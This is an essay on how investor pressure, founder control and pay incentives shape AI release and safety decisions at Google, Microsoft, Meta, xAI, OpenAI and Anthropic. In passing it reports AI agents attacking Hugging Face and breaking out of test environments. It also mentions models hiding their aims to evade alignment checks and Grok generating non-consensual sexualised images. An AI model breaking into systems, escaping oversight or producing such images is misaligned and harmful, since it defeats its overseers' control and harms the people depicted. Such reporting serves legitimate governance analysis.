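Google DeepMind could delay a Gemini model by several months without worrying about how to pay its staff, because its parent company is rich. Alphabet had $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more that quarter than its operations brought in. At that rate the reserve would last more than seven years, even without the money it was also raising from lenders and shareholders. OpenAI, by contrast, was struggling in December to close a funding round.

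Money is less help with the shortage of chips. In his April interview, Pichai said that Google could not spend $400 billion in a year even if it had the money, because there was not enough memory, chip manufacturing or power to buy. A larger budget from Alphabet would not by itself solve DeepMind's shortage, so DeepMind has to persuade Pichai to take capacity from another division.

Investors also put pressure on releases, though in one case at Google the pressure affected the announcement more than the release. On 28 October Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, hours before publishing weak results. CNA described the announcement as an attempt to pre-empt the results and counter the impression that Google had fallen behind in AI. Alphabet's shares still fell more than 10% after hours. Carbon has advanced hacking abilities, and Google initially offered it only to selected cyber defenders.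 Google could therefore tell investors that it had a leading model without letting everyone use it.

This approach is less useful against slow growth in Search. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reported that advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below expectations, and that Google attributed a larger-than-expected slowdown in search advertising to greater use of AI Mode, its chatbot for searching the web. Google needs AI products that earn money from the people who are leaving ordinary search, and a restricted model for cyber defenders will not do that. A parent company with a large established business can wait longer, but it also has more to lose if a rival's product takes its customers.

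Selling other companies' models gives Microsoft a different protection. Hood said in July that demand for Azure was growing whichever model customers chose, and Nadella said that every model in Microsoft's products was replaceable. Executives would lose little by holding back an MAI model for three months, because Copilot could use one from OpenAI or Anthropic in the meantime.

The same arrangement can weaken safeguards. Nadella took the Hugging Face attack as evidence that customers should not depend on a single model, because they "can't be subject to the refusals of one model". A defender repairing a hacked system may well need a second model if the first refuses to help. But an attacker might need one for the same reason, and a company that makes switching easy helps both.

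Investors were happier with Microsoft than with Alphabet in October. Microsoft's shares rose more than 4% after hours on the day it reported Azure's 48% growth, and Martin noted that its free cash flow, the money left after investment, was still positive at $18.6 billion. The shares had fallen in January, when Hood explained that she had kept chips back from Azure. Researchers at Microsoft do not have to worry about the company running out of money, but they compete for chips with Azure, whose growth is the figure investors watch most closely.

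## Meta and xAI under a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, can each outvote all the other shareholders of his company combined. Each can therefore remove the directors who formally supervise him.

Company filings are good evidence of the votes and the spending. Outsiders know much less about individual decisions, and most of what they know comes from leaked documents, unnamed employees, undecided lawsuits and the founders' own posts.

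### How the votes add up

At both companies a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. The public buys Class A shares, while the founders hold most of the Class B shares. Meta (2026) reported that holders of about 1,758 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares took part in its annual meeting on 27 May, with 92.19% of all votes between them. If every Class B share took part, Class B carried about

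(342 × 10) ÷ (1,758 + 342 × 10) × 92.19% ≈ 61%

of Meta's votes. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares but only roughly 13% of the company, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

Some votes are always absent, so Class B had 66% of those present at the meeting. Even if all the other shareholders had agreed, they would have lost by nearly two to one. Barchart (2026) reported that every outside proposal failed. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* shows that investors had been pressing Meta to move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years. They had also been pressing it to publish separate voting results for each share class.

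Separate results would matter because the combined total can hide strong support among other shareholders. Suppose Zuckerberg casts 66% of the votes at a meeting, all against a proposal, and the proposal gets 30% overall. The other shareholders cast the remaining 34%, so about 88% of their votes are in favour.

Musk's control is tighter than Zuckerberg's. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the company sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX estimated in its *S-1/A#2* that he would hold about 82.3% after the sale if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares. Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board. Musk is also the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman.

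Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling shareholder from some of its rules, such as the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intended to use such exemptions.

A director at either company can ask questions, argue, resign or vote against the founder. But if she helps block a model he wants to release, he can replace her. OpenAI's directors removed Altman for five days in 2023, whereas directors at Meta or SpaceX would need the founder's votes to keep their jobs. An employee with a serious objection therefore has to persuade the founder or somebody he listens to, or go to a reporter, a regulator or a court.

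Even a controlling founder can't study every decision, so staff have real authority over most decisions and may act on what they think the founder wants.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to judge what Meta's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

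Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were mistakes and contradicted the company's policies. Meta removed those examples after Reuters asked about them.

Approval by three departments ought to have caught such a mistake. If each department independently noticed 70% of serious errors, all three would miss one only 2.7% of the time:

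0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Departments are not independent when they share a boss and know his opinion. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for launching digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Nobody has shown that he read the rules, but his complaints may have affected them even if he didn't.

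Better evidence of Zuckerberg's role emerged in January 2026, when Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In early 2024, safety staff had objected to AI companions that could have romantic conversations involving minors. According to a summary of one meeting, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. An employee wrote that colleagues had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the product's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

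Stone replied that New Mexico had picked its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions should not be available to younger users. The messages also support the second claim. Zuckerberg set some limits himself but rejected others that his safety staff wanted, and the staff could not appeal to anyone above him. The state later won its case, which was mainly about children's safety on Meta's social networks. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the jury found Meta had wilfully violated the state's consumer protection law.

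### Automating product risk reviews

Meta also changed who reviews new features. For years, human reviewers checked whether most product changes might threaten privacy, endanger young people or spread harmful content, and product teams needed their approval before launch. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team would then confirm it had met.

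Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues. The documents NPR saw suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

A good argument for the plan is that it would give reviewers more time for the changes they still review. In a hypothetical example, reviewers have 1,000 hours for 1,000 product changes, or one hour each. If software handles 900 routine changes, they can spend ten hours on each of the other 100, which may be enough to understand them. Aghion and Tirole would expect reviewers with more time per case to have more real authority.

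The danger is that the software will sort a serious change as routine. If 1% of the 900 changes sorted as routine are serious, nine launch without an expert looking at them. The software relies on answers from the team that wants to launch the change, which may not recognise a privacy risk and has no incentive to look hard for one. Fama and Jensen would object that the people proposing a decision now do much of the work of approving it. Meta could reduce the danger by having people check a random sample of the automated decisions and publishing how many they reversed.

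NPR's report does not establish whether Zuckerberg ordered the change himself.

### Who approves Meta's frontier models and who gets the chips

The February 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model is "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out such an attack, and Meta promises not to release it until safeguards reduce the risk. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely make the attack possible, in which case Meta promises to stop development. Specialists test the model, and an unnamed group of senior decision-makers considers the results and decides whether the model can go ahead.

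The framework gives no board committee or outside body the power to block a release. It does not explicitly reserve the decision for Zuckerberg either, but everyone in the group works for him, directly or indirectly. The framework does not cover the chatbot rules or most product reviews, because they concern lesser harms.

Less is public about how Meta divides its chips. Its advertising systems, which choose what billions of people see, need large numbers of them, and so does Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Zuckerberg created in 2025 to build new models under Alexandr Wang. In its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting, Meta (2026) names Dina Powell McCormick, a senior executive, as a co-lead of a team called Meta Compute. The team's name suggests that it plans the supply of computing power, but not that it settles disputes over who gets it.

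Those disputes probably end with Zuckerberg. In December 2025 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that two of his longest-serving executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's team to use Facebook and Instagram data to build a model that would improve feeds and advertising. Wang thought the team should catch up with OpenAI and Google first. All three report to Zuckerberg, so no one else could easily decide between them.

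Zuckerberg has made one public promise about how Meta divides its computing power. In a post on 15 September 2026, he wrote that Meta had committed the "significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), a report in Telugu, includes the full text of the post.

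The promise leaves him almost complete freedom. Suppose Meta has 100,000 chips, with 35,000 used to select advertisements and posts, 25,000 to run chatbots and 40,000 to train models. It could count the first two groups, 60% of the total, as serving people. It could then move 20,000 chips from chatbots to advertising, or count the training of any future product as serving people, and still keep its promise. OpenAI's promise of 20% for safety research was also hard to measure, but Meta's doesn't include a figure at all.

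### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot. People can use it privately or tag it in a post on the social network X, where it replies in public. According to Virginia's later lawsuit, all Grok users got tools for making and editing images in December 2025. Late that month, many users found they could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to undress them.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* (Gold, 2026). Of the images showing people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and most of these people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation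 of children.

Former staff told the Washington Post that Musk spent more time at xAI after leaving his government post in 2025 and pushed for new measures of success, such as how many seconds people actively used the product. The company relaxed its filters for sexual content and launched sexualised AI characters despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks, according to HuffPost Greece's *Αποκάλυψη Washington Post*, which summarises the investigation. Only a few people at xAI worked on safety at the time.

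One source with knowledge of xAI also told Gold that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Several members of the safety team had left in the weeks before the images spread. In the early days of the trend, Musk reposted pictures of people in bikinis, including himself and Bill Gates, so an employee who wanted to restrict the feature almost certainly knew he was taking part.

New Mexico makes a stronger claim in a lawsuit it filed on 1 December 2026. According to Faisal, the state alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok could produce such material even when nobody asked for it, and that managers dismissed or ignored them. No court has tested these allegations. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) notes that similar lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on press investigations, so those two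 do not independently confirm the press reports. Internal emails produced for a trial would provide independent evidence.

### How the limits came

xAI restricted the feature in stages, under growing pressure from outside. On 1 January an employee told a complaining user that the team was looking into the problem. On 4 January X promised to remove illegal content and suspend the accounts responsible, and Musk warned that people who made such content would face consequences, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. Both statements were about punishing users, and Grok went on making the images.

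Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and xAI limited image generation and editing to paying users. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable". California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and ordered the company to stop two days later, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). X also announced that Grok would no longer produce sexualised images in public posts, with further limits where such images were illegal.

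Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok in private conversations by uploading fully clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person had not agreed or would be distressed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to Dagens' *Reuters finds Grok still creates sexualised images despite curbs*. If each request was an independent trial, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused similar requests, so xAI could have built stronger safeguards with the technology available at the time.

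xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly sent a standard reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026). His denial is narrower than the complaints, which also concern adults and images of children who are partly clothed.

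Britain's media regulator welcomed the January limits but kept its investigation open, as did the European Commission. Attorneys general from 35 American states and territories asked xAI how it would prevent such images, delete existing ones and give people control over whether Grok could edit their photographs. Baltimore sued in March. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit images on Grok's platform.

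xAI now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. It says that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that people who make such material should be prosecuted. It has sued several users, and Maruf reported one of the first cases in July in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. According to News From The States, the company has also challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people, arguing that the law extends far beyond its purpose.

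Only xAI could make Grok refuse to produce abuse material, and refusals would have prevented much of the harm. Users who make this material commit crimes, as the company says, but lawsuits against them come after the harm is done.

### What xAI's risk framework covers

The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* would have been little help to an employee who objected. It deals mainly with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The company says it intends to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing a particular risk, and that it may temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely.

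A risk owner is the kind of named person Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for, provided the company appoints one and lets that person stop something. Sexualised images of real people are not among the main catastrophic risks in the framework. They broke xAI's acceptable use policy, but that policy restricts users and gives no employee the power to withdraw a feature. Musk could have switched off image editing on the first day, but the safety team apparently had no way to do so without his agreement.

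OpenAI's framework has the same gap, so it did not cover the flattery update of April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that update within days, but its own users were complaining about it, whereas many of the people Grok harmed did not use Grok.

### Spending that other shareholders cannot refuse

Musk's control also lets him spend heavily on AI. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had $3.2 billion in revenue and accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). SpaceX's investment in AI was about four times the segment's revenue and exceeded its investment in rockets and its Starlink satellite internet service combined. In the first quarter of 2026, the segment accounted for $7.72 billion of the group's $10.1 billion in capital spending and lost $2.5 billion, Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported.

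Starlink's profits paid for part of this. Investors who would rather have kept those profits could sell their shares but couldn't stop Musk. He rents some of the resulting computing power to Anthropic, so the investors may still benefit from the spending. Either way, it shows that a founder who is free to lose money can use that freedom to move faster as easily as to wait.

### The case for founder control and the Muse delay

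A controlling founder can stop a release immediately, without calling a board meeting or convincing investors, and nobody can dismiss him for missing a quarter's revenue. If he cares about harm to strangers, he can accept a loss that other shareholders would refuse. The public can also easily hold him responsible, whereas OpenAI has not named who ordered its pauses in 2026.

Zuckerberg wrote in a September post that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security, without first asking competitors to do the same. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent, which carries out tasks for its user, but some other reports called it a model.

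A delay of that length could have been expensive. Suppose Muse would have earned $500 million a month and Meta held it back for four months. The company would lose $2 billion. Zuckerberg, with his 13% stake, would bear about $260 million of that, a real sacrifice, but the other shareholders would bear $1.74 billion. They had bought their shares knowing that he could do this.

The evidence that Meta made such a sacrifice is thin, because it comes from Zuckerberg. He made the claim in a post three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, to argue that each company could manage its own pace. He did not give the original launch date, describe the problem or identify who raised it. Software companies often delay products that do not work well enough, and an agent that ignores its user's instructions is unsafe and hard to sell.

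Zuckerberg denied that safety and profit conflicted in this case. He called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us", and argued that customers would reject agents that did not do what they were asked and that companies faced large liabilities for harm. If he was right, an ordinary board would also have had commercial reasons to approve the delay. OpenAI, which has no controlling shareholder, also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

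The delay therefore counts in Zuckerberg's favour but is weak evidence that founder control works as a safeguard. The evidence would be stronger if he had stopped a release because of the danger to people outside the company, even though Meta's other shareholders wanted it and it would have been profitable even after the likely lawsuits. Meta could make the Muse case easier to judge by publishing the test results that caused the delay and the ones that ended it.

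## What a delay costs the people who approve releases

Zuckerberg did not say what the Muse delay cost Meta. An invented example shows how an executive might work out such a cost. A company's revenue runs at $70 billion a year, and a new model would add 10%, or $7 billion a year. By delaying the model for two weeks, the company loses

$7 billion × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $268 million.

Suppose an accident with the model would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole, including the company, $100 billion. Two more weeks of testing might lower the chance of that accident. The delay pays for the company only if it lowers the chance by more than

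$268 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 5.4 percentage points,

but it pays for society at

$268 million ÷ $100 billion ≈ 0.27 percentage points.

Between these two figures, the company and society have opposite interests. If the extra tests would lower the chance by one percentage point, waiting would save society $1 billion on average but the company only $50 million, so a board that thought only of its shareholders would release the model.

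An executive who waits anyway will rarely be able to show that she was right. If her delay lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, it prevents an accident in one case out of 100, and even then nobody sees the accident it prevented. In the other 99 cases, she has cost the company $268 million without changing whether an accident happens.

The revenue in the example is realistic, but the accident figures are guesses. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its amended prospectus, or about $68 billion a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so losing another $268 million would have increased the loss by almost half.

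### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out chip contracts. At the end of September Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and it owes this money whether or not it delays a model. Such a company saves very little by waiting, so most of the lost revenue is lost profit. It can recover some of that profit by using the idle chips to run older models. If those chips earned $100 million in the two weeks, the delay would cost $168 million and the company's break-even point would fall to 3.4 points.

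The effect on later revenue could be much larger. If customers simply wait for the model, most of the $268 million arrives two weeks late and the delay costs little. But Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% in the third quarter, and if a delay set back all of a company's growth at that rate by two weeks, its revenue at any given date would be about 5.7% lower. On $70 billion a year, that is $4 billion. The delay would then benefit the company financially only if it lowered the chance of an accident by at least 80 percentage points. This case is extreme, because a company's growth seldom depends entirely on one model.

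Losing customers to rivals widens the gap between the company's break-even point and society's. When a customer switches to a competitor, the company loses the sale but the customer still gets a model, so society loses less than the company does, unless the competitor is more careless. Society also loses the benefit to users beyond what they pay, which the example omits. If that benefit came to $500 million in two weeks, society's break-even point would rise to 0.77 points, still far below the company's.

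Insurance could narrow the gap, because insurers charge careless customers more. But the worst accidents may be too large to insure, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. Without insurers, no outside business has a financial reason to check the company's estimate of the risk. The company also cannot lose more than it owns, so victims bear any losses beyond that.

An executive can quickly calculate the revenue lost to a delay, but the chance of an accident is the hardest part to estimate, and it may be getting harder. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

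### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to work harder on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina gave pupils answers to a state test to improve her rating.

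In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee decides how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees an imperfect measure of the results and pays a fixed salary β plus a bonus at the rate α. With a single task and effort t, the job is worth this much to the employee:

α × μ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ × r × α² × σ².

Here μ(t) is the result the employer expects to measure, C(t) is the employee's cost of effort, r is how much the employee dislikes risk, and σ² is how unreliable the measure is. The last term explains why employers avoid large bonuses for things they measure badly. Such a bonus makes pay depend heavily on luck, so the employer has to offer more money to make up for the risk.

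Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that when an employee has several tasks, the burden of the work depends on the total effort. A bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. They conclude that a fixed salary can be best if one important task is hard to measure, even when the employer can measure another well.

In an invented example, a product manager works 40 hours a week. An hour spent increasing usage is worth $200 to her company, and each of the first 15 hours spent looking for safety problems is worth $300. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to prefer either task, so she follows instructions and spends 25 hours on usage and 15 on safety, which produces $9,500 of value. The company then starts paying her a bonus for usage, and she works 44 hours, all on usage. The usage figures look excellent, but the value she produces falls to $8,800.

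ChatGPT's flattery update fits this pattern, since Turley had made return visits a main measure of success and managers approved a version that did well on it. Brockman's December memo replaced that measure with revenue, which is also much easier to measure than safety. However, no published account of either episode shows that anybody's pay depended on these measures, so the theory applies only if managers reward good figures in other ways, such as promotions or chips. They probably do, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the cost of delay.

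Paying people for safety can backfire. A bonus for having few incidents gives staff a reason not to report them. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients, and a safety team could similarly choose tests that the model will pass.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one employee, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on steadier pay. A company could pay its sales staff commission and its safety testers a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that restrictions can replace rewards, so a company could stop product teams from using chips set aside for safety tests. Separating the jobs is not enough if both teams still compete for the same chips and work towards the same launch date.

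Few companies had promised even to create the separate jobs when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only company to describe a similar post in detail. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Stelling and colleagues say such arrangements help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety in other dangerous industries. They assessed the companies' documents rather than their behaviour, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

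### Staff shares and when people sell them

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision to be challenged by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on its going ahead. A safety tester on a fixed salary does not fully meet that condition if she also owns shares in the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, roughly a third of the total. Brockman, who probably helps decide how OpenAI uses its chips, said in court that his shares were worth about $30 billion. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, he would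 lose about $300 million on paper.

An accident would also reduce the value of his shares. Owning shares therefore gives executives a reason to avoid accidents that hurt the company, but no extra reason to avoid harm to strangers. In the first example, an executive who owned 1% of the company would bear 1% of both the cost of the delay and the company's loss from an accident, so her break-even point would be 5.4 points, the same as the company's.

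Planning to sell shares soon can make someone who approves releases less careful. Suppose she plans to sell $10 million of shares next month, and a successful launch would raise the price by 2%. She gains $200,000 if the launch comes before the sale, and an accident six months later would not reduce what she made on those shares. OpenAI required staff to hold shares for at least two years before selling, but that rule does not require anyone to keep them after a release.

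OpenAI completed another staff share sale, worth about $7 billion, in August 2026. Walter (2026) reports in *OpenAI-Aktie* that the price valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in its March funding round. Staff who sold weeks after the attack on Hugging Face therefore received a price that investors had set before it. This time OpenAI bought the shares with its own money. It spent about 26 times the cost of the two-week delay in the example, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI could not afford such a delay.

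No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI approved a release to raise the price of their shares. Most of the people who sold shares had no say over releases.

### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's shares also gave it power over departing employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's early test of GPT-4, refused when he left that spring. The New York Times put his stake at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

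Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. His signature shows that he formally approved this power, but he may not have read the clause. OpenAI removed the provision, told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

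The power could deter former employees from speaking out even if OpenAI never used it. If a former employee with $2 million of equity thought that speaking out carried a 10% risk of losing it, the expected loss was $200,000. Few people would give up that much to tell a reporter that their old employer had rushed a test. OpenAI also decided who could take part in its share sales, and former employees worried that it would exclude critics, whose equity would be of little use if they couldn't sell it. The October 2025 sale did include former employees.

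The agreements could have affected releases indirectly. Testers who resign over a rushed launch are among the few people who can tell directors, regulators and the public what went wrong. If they stay silent, executives can rush another launch with less fear of exposure.

### What a stock market listing adds

OpenAI still plans to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did so in November 2026. Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on their first day, opening at $111.50 after being offered at $83, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An employee's shares worth $5 million at the offer price were worth $6.7 million at the opening price. Companies usually make staff wait some months before selling, and during that time employees can see every day how a delay or an accident has affected the value of their shares.

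Public shareholders have "zero voice" in running Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so they can press for a release only by selling their shares. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 while preparing to list, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in arguing that investors' money "bets on speed" and keeps companies from slowing down.

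A listing can also make delay easier to afford. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its share sale, nearly 300 times the cost of the delay in the example. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and wrote that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". The promise is clear, but it includes no test of whether he has kept it. A few weeks earlier, after reading the prospectus, thezvi had concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

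Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose their risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who said that AI was "not an ordinary technology risk". According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.

Such warnings protect the company too. A shareholder who has read about a danger can hardly complain later that the company hid it, and executives can publish the warning without changing any release. The duty to disclose matters more when the danger is specific. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as possible when it had already happened. If testers report in writing that a model has escaped from a test, the company's lawyers must ask whether the company can still describe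 escapes as hypothetical. Safety staff who lose an argument with the product team may therefore find the lawyers more receptive.

### The commercial case for caution

Some executives argue that safety is good business, and the example may greatly understate what an accident would cost the company. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reported that two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If two customers provided the same share of the example company's revenue, split equally, each would pay it $7 billion a year, as much as the new model would add. If an accident drove one of them away for three years, the cost of the accident would rise from $5 billion to $26 billion, and the break-even point would fall from 5.4 points to about 1.

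A bank that lets an AI agent work in its systems needs the agent to follow instructions and stay within the systems it is allowed to use. If a supplier's agents break into other companies' systems, the bank may take its business elsewhere. A reputation for reliability can also win business customers, so a careful company might recover some of the revenue it lost by delaying a release.

Flaws are also expensive to fix after a release. Anthropic warned investors that it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Its customers might then have to change software they had built on the model. Lawsuits and the time engineers spend on repairs instead of new products add to the expense.

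This argument is strong for accidents that harm customers, but weaker for accidents that harm other people. A model that helps a criminal design a weapon may still work well for the bank. Disgust or fear of regulation might drive customers away, but they have less reason to leave than if the model had damaged their own systems. Commercial pressure therefore gives a company more reason to make its models reliable than to prevent their misuse.

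Revenue also pays for safety research, and researchers need access to the best models to study how those models go wrong. If the company in the example spent 3% of its revenue on safety research, the new model would add $210 million a year to that budget. A two-week delay would cost the budget only about $8 million, so the need to fund research is a poor reason to skip the tests, even though it is a good reason to build a profitable company.

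### Did companies pause before or after harm was visible?

The pauses of 2026 show that executives are sometimes willing to stop despite the disadvantages. Most of the pauses came after something visibly went wrong. OpenAI restricted its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and halted more of it in September after a model in training reached the internet.

Anthropic began searching records of its own tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its pauses followed that search. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it scanned roughly 141,000 records and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July, and later a fourth. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found, but the harm had happened by then.

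OpenAI had earlier warnings, including the unauthorised traffic that its engineers noticed in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe how OpenAI rebuilt a service that its agents had been misusing and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI's staff seem to have misunderstood the problem in these cases, so money may not have been the main reason they failed to stop sooner. Commercial pressure could still have mattered if it left them too little time to investigate.

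Some companies held back or restricted a model before it was publicly known to have harmed anyone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, although the Hugging Face attack had already shown how a disobedient agent could harm the company. Zuckerberg says that Meta delayed Muse's release, but he has not published the evidence. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best example, because it came before the summer's incidents were public.

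After an accident, even a company with no concern for strangers might stop, because its executives can see the lawsuits and worried customers. Delaying a release to lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point would be a much harder test of that concern, since shareholders would lose and society would gain. Restricting Mythos Preview may have been such a decision. Outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic expected to earn from a wider release and how much danger it thought it was avoiding to judge it.

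## Rules and proposals for who may stop a model

At most frontier AI companies, the executives who answer for revenue also decide whether to release a model. Few companies promise in their published frameworks that anyone else can block a release. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now make companies describe who is responsible for safety, but mostly let them choose who, if anyone, may stop a model. Researchers have proposed internal auditors and outside supervisors. The best evidence on whether such people make a difference comes from banks.

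### How the published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each practice ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework fully committed the company to it. Saying the company "may" do something scored lower than saying it "will". The median overall score was 18%.

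| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 0% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

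The companies scored much higher for describing how they decide than for giving anyone the power to object. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on their procedures for approving development or release, but seven scored 10% or less on having someone whose job is to challenge management. Most did not make clear who has a veto, though a framework may specify which reports go to which executive.

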